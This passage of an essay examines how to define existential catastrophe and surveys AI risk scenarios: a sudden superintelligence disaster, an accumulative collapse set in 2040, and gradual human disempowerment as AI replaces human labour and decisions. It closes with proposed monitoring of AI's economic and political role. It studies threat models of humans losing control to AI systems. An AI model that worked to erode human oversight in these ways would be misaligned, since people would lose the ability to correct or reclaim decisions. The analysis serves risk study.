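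If people then discovered the truth, the news would be terrible, but their prospects would be no worse than the day before. It seems natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery only revealed it.

Whether a definition gives this answer depends on how it changes the probabilities. "Conditioning" on an event means treating it as evidence, so conditioning on a barometer's fall raises the probability of a storm. "Imaging" on an event means asking what would follow if it happened, while holding fixed everything it doesn't cause. Imaging on the barometer's fall leaves the probability of a storm unchanged, because a falling barometer doesn't cause storms.

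To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the future is worth 100 if the regime falls and 0 if it is permanent. Before the discovery, people have evidence for a 20 per cent chance that the regime is permanent, so the expected value is 80. They have a 50 per cent chance of finding convincing proof of permanence if the regime is permanent, and a 0.5 per cent chance of finding equally convincing but false proof if it isn't.

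| | Chance that the regime is permanent | Expected value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 20% | 80 | – |
| Conditioning on the discovery | 96% | About 4 | 95% |
| Imaging on the discovery | 20% | 80 | None |

Under conditioning, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe, even if α is 90 per cent. Finding proof of a lock-in doesn't create one, so Greaves prefers imaging, under which the discovery isn't a catastrophe. She thinks the result under conditioning would do little practical harm, though, because nobody would have a reason to suppress the investigation. Suppressing it would also make people less likely to learn that the regime was weak.

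Imaging gives the right answer about the takeover only if we describe the takeover fully. If, on our evidence, a dictatorship has a 20 per cent chance of being permanent, the expected loss from "a dictatorship takes over" is only about a fifth of humanity's potential. The loss from "a dictatorship takes over with technology that makes it permanent" is nearly total. The people living through the takeover would have only the first description.

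Greaves raises another difficulty about dates. Suppose a permanent lock-in happened in 2010 and everyone has known about it ever since. By 2023, people's probabilities already include it, so neither conditioning nor imaging on it changes anything, and the lock-in doesn't seem to be a catastrophe. One reply is that an event counts as a catastrophe relative to a time, and the lock-in was a catastrophe by the probabilities people had before it happened.

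### Ten small steps

Both difficulties disappear if the definition uses objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. An existential catastrophe then occurs between two dates if the expected value of humanity's future falls by more than α over that period. In Secret Lock-in, the chance of recovery collapses when the dictators take over, and the discovery doesn't change it.

These chances can't come from fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens has a probability of 1 all along. Greaves means chance in the everyday sense, as when we say a tossed coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, or when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. It is unclear which science such chances should come from, and she leans towards evidence and imaging instead.

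The version with two dates does have the advantage that it can recognize a loss with no decisive event. Suppose humanity takes ten steps over several centuries, and each removes 20 per cent of the expected value that remains:

| After step | Expected value remaining | Total loss since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 80 | 20% |
| 2 | 64 | 36% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 41.0 | 59.0% |
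| 10 | 10.7 | 89.3% |
| 11 | 8.6 | 91.4% |

No single step comes close to a 50 per cent loss, so someone who judged each step separately would never find a catastrophe. Measured from start to end, the ten steps remove 89.3 per cent, which is well past the lower threshold and just short of the higher one. An eleventh step would pass the higher threshold too.

With α at 50 per cent, the total loss passes the threshold at the fourth step. But the fourth step removed no larger a share of what remained than the others did, and any four steps in a row would remove 59 per cent. We can say that a catastrophe happened between two dates even if we can't name the day. Imaging could give a similar result if we treated all ten steps as one long event.

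Expected value can fall suddenly even when living conditions decline slowly, because it already takes account of what is likely to happen. If the first step made the other nine inevitable, expected value would fall by 89 per cent at once, even if the damage took another thousand years to appear. An evolutionary whimper that nobody could stop would follow this pattern.

A disaster that was already very likely may not count as an existential catastrophe when it happens, because the expected value of the future was low beforehand. Suppose the future would be worth 100 without the decline and 10.7 with it, and the whole decline had a 90 per cent chance of happening at the start. The expected value at the start would be only about 20, and the decline would reduce it by about 45 per cent, which is below both thresholds. Choosing an earlier starting date, before the decline became likely, would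 solve this, but the definition gives no rule for choosing one.

### Slow causes and a sudden collapse

Ord avoids these puzzles by using "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, which excludes a series of events that are bad only when added together. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him as an example of the conventional view. She contrasts the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster, with the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

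Her main illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have destroyed trust, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. In a society with more trust and fewer weaknesses, the same attack might have caused only brief disruption.

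The causes build up slowly in this story, but the collapse is sudden, as in the Flash Crash. The outcome is a crunch rather than a shriek, because civilization collapses for good before becoming posthuman.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread around the world, but a weaker reason to think nobody would ever rebuild, which she would also have to show.

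### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to this loss, without a collapse or an AI that plots to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to serve human interests.

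This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that has humans oversee every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officers may fall behind a rival that uses machines. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill if they expect AI to replace it, which makes society depend on AI even sooner.

The argument resembles Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, with human involvement in place of the expensive hobby. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar distinction between relative and absolute losses. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI systems can outbid them.

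Relative disempowerment is the closer match to a shriek. Growth, low crime and efficient public services could hide it for decades. By the end, almost all economic activity might serve purposes unrelated to people, while individuals lived no worse than they do today. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

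Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice the loss and still fail to stop it, because losses in one area weaken their defences in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Attempts to help can also backfire. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income relieves poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers often have little need to listen to the public.

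The mechanism is believable, but it explains how people could lose influence better than why they could never regain it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or replace whoever makes the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) counts disempowerment as existential only if people have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction, along with any realistic way to get it back.

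The paper also gives this outcome its own branch in the calculation of risk:

P(existential outcome) = P(existential outcome with a civilization-scale catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without one)

Gradual disempowerment can belong to the last term. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance that such a catastrophe leads to a permanent loss. The risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is then 2 per cent. A further 3 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe would bring the total to 5 per cent, and an analyst who studied only catastrophes would miss more than half of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* estimates neither risk, but makes clear that leaving out permanent loss without a catastrophe amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

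### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out society's reactions. Jedlička finds only feedback that makes the danger worse, and no serious opposition or conflict, in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. People's response to what they believe is coming can change what happens. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money until it does. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause political upheaval before such AI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". It could stop a slow decline, reverse it or replace it with a sudden crisis.

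The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution and explain why an AI-equipped state might defeat them. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding by watching them more closely, and she allows for temporary recoveries. But a slow process gives people many chances to resist, and neither paper shows that resistance would keep failing.

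These chances help less if they shrink over time. If people had a 20 per cent chance of reversing the trend in each of ten decades, the trend would have only about an 11 per cent chance of continuing through the century. If their chance began at 20 per cent but halved every decade as they lost influence, that figure would be about 65 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues in effect expect something like the second pattern. Jedlička gives reasons to doubt it, since growing alarm could strengthen resistance over time. Past cases are little help in choosing between the two patterns, because every past government and economy has needed human workers.

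### What early warning would look like

The usual measures of success may not reveal a slow loss, since income and public safety could both improve while people lost control. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. In politics, they would track whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand, whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do, and what role AI plays in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

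Kasirzadeh thinks this kind of monitoring should be spread among many bodies, each responsible for one sector and sharing its data with the others, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. To guard against a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, she instead recommends central, international oversight of the most advanced AI projects, because there might be no time to collect reports from every sector.

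None of these measures directly shows whether people could reverse a change. A hospital that lets AI make most of its diagnoses might still be able to return to human doctors within a week, while another might use AI for only one task but have no staff who remember how to do it. One practical test would be to withdraw an AI system briefly and see whether people could take over its work. In politics, the equivalent would be to check whether a legislature could still overrule an automated agency and have its decision carried out.

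Regulators would also need a fixed starting point for comparison. In the ten-step example, an alarm set to go off at a 30 per cent loss would never go off if regulators compared each step only with the one before. If they measured from the beginning, it would go off at the second step, with 64 per cent of the expected value left to protect. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open research question, so nobody can yet say how much loss of influence is too much.
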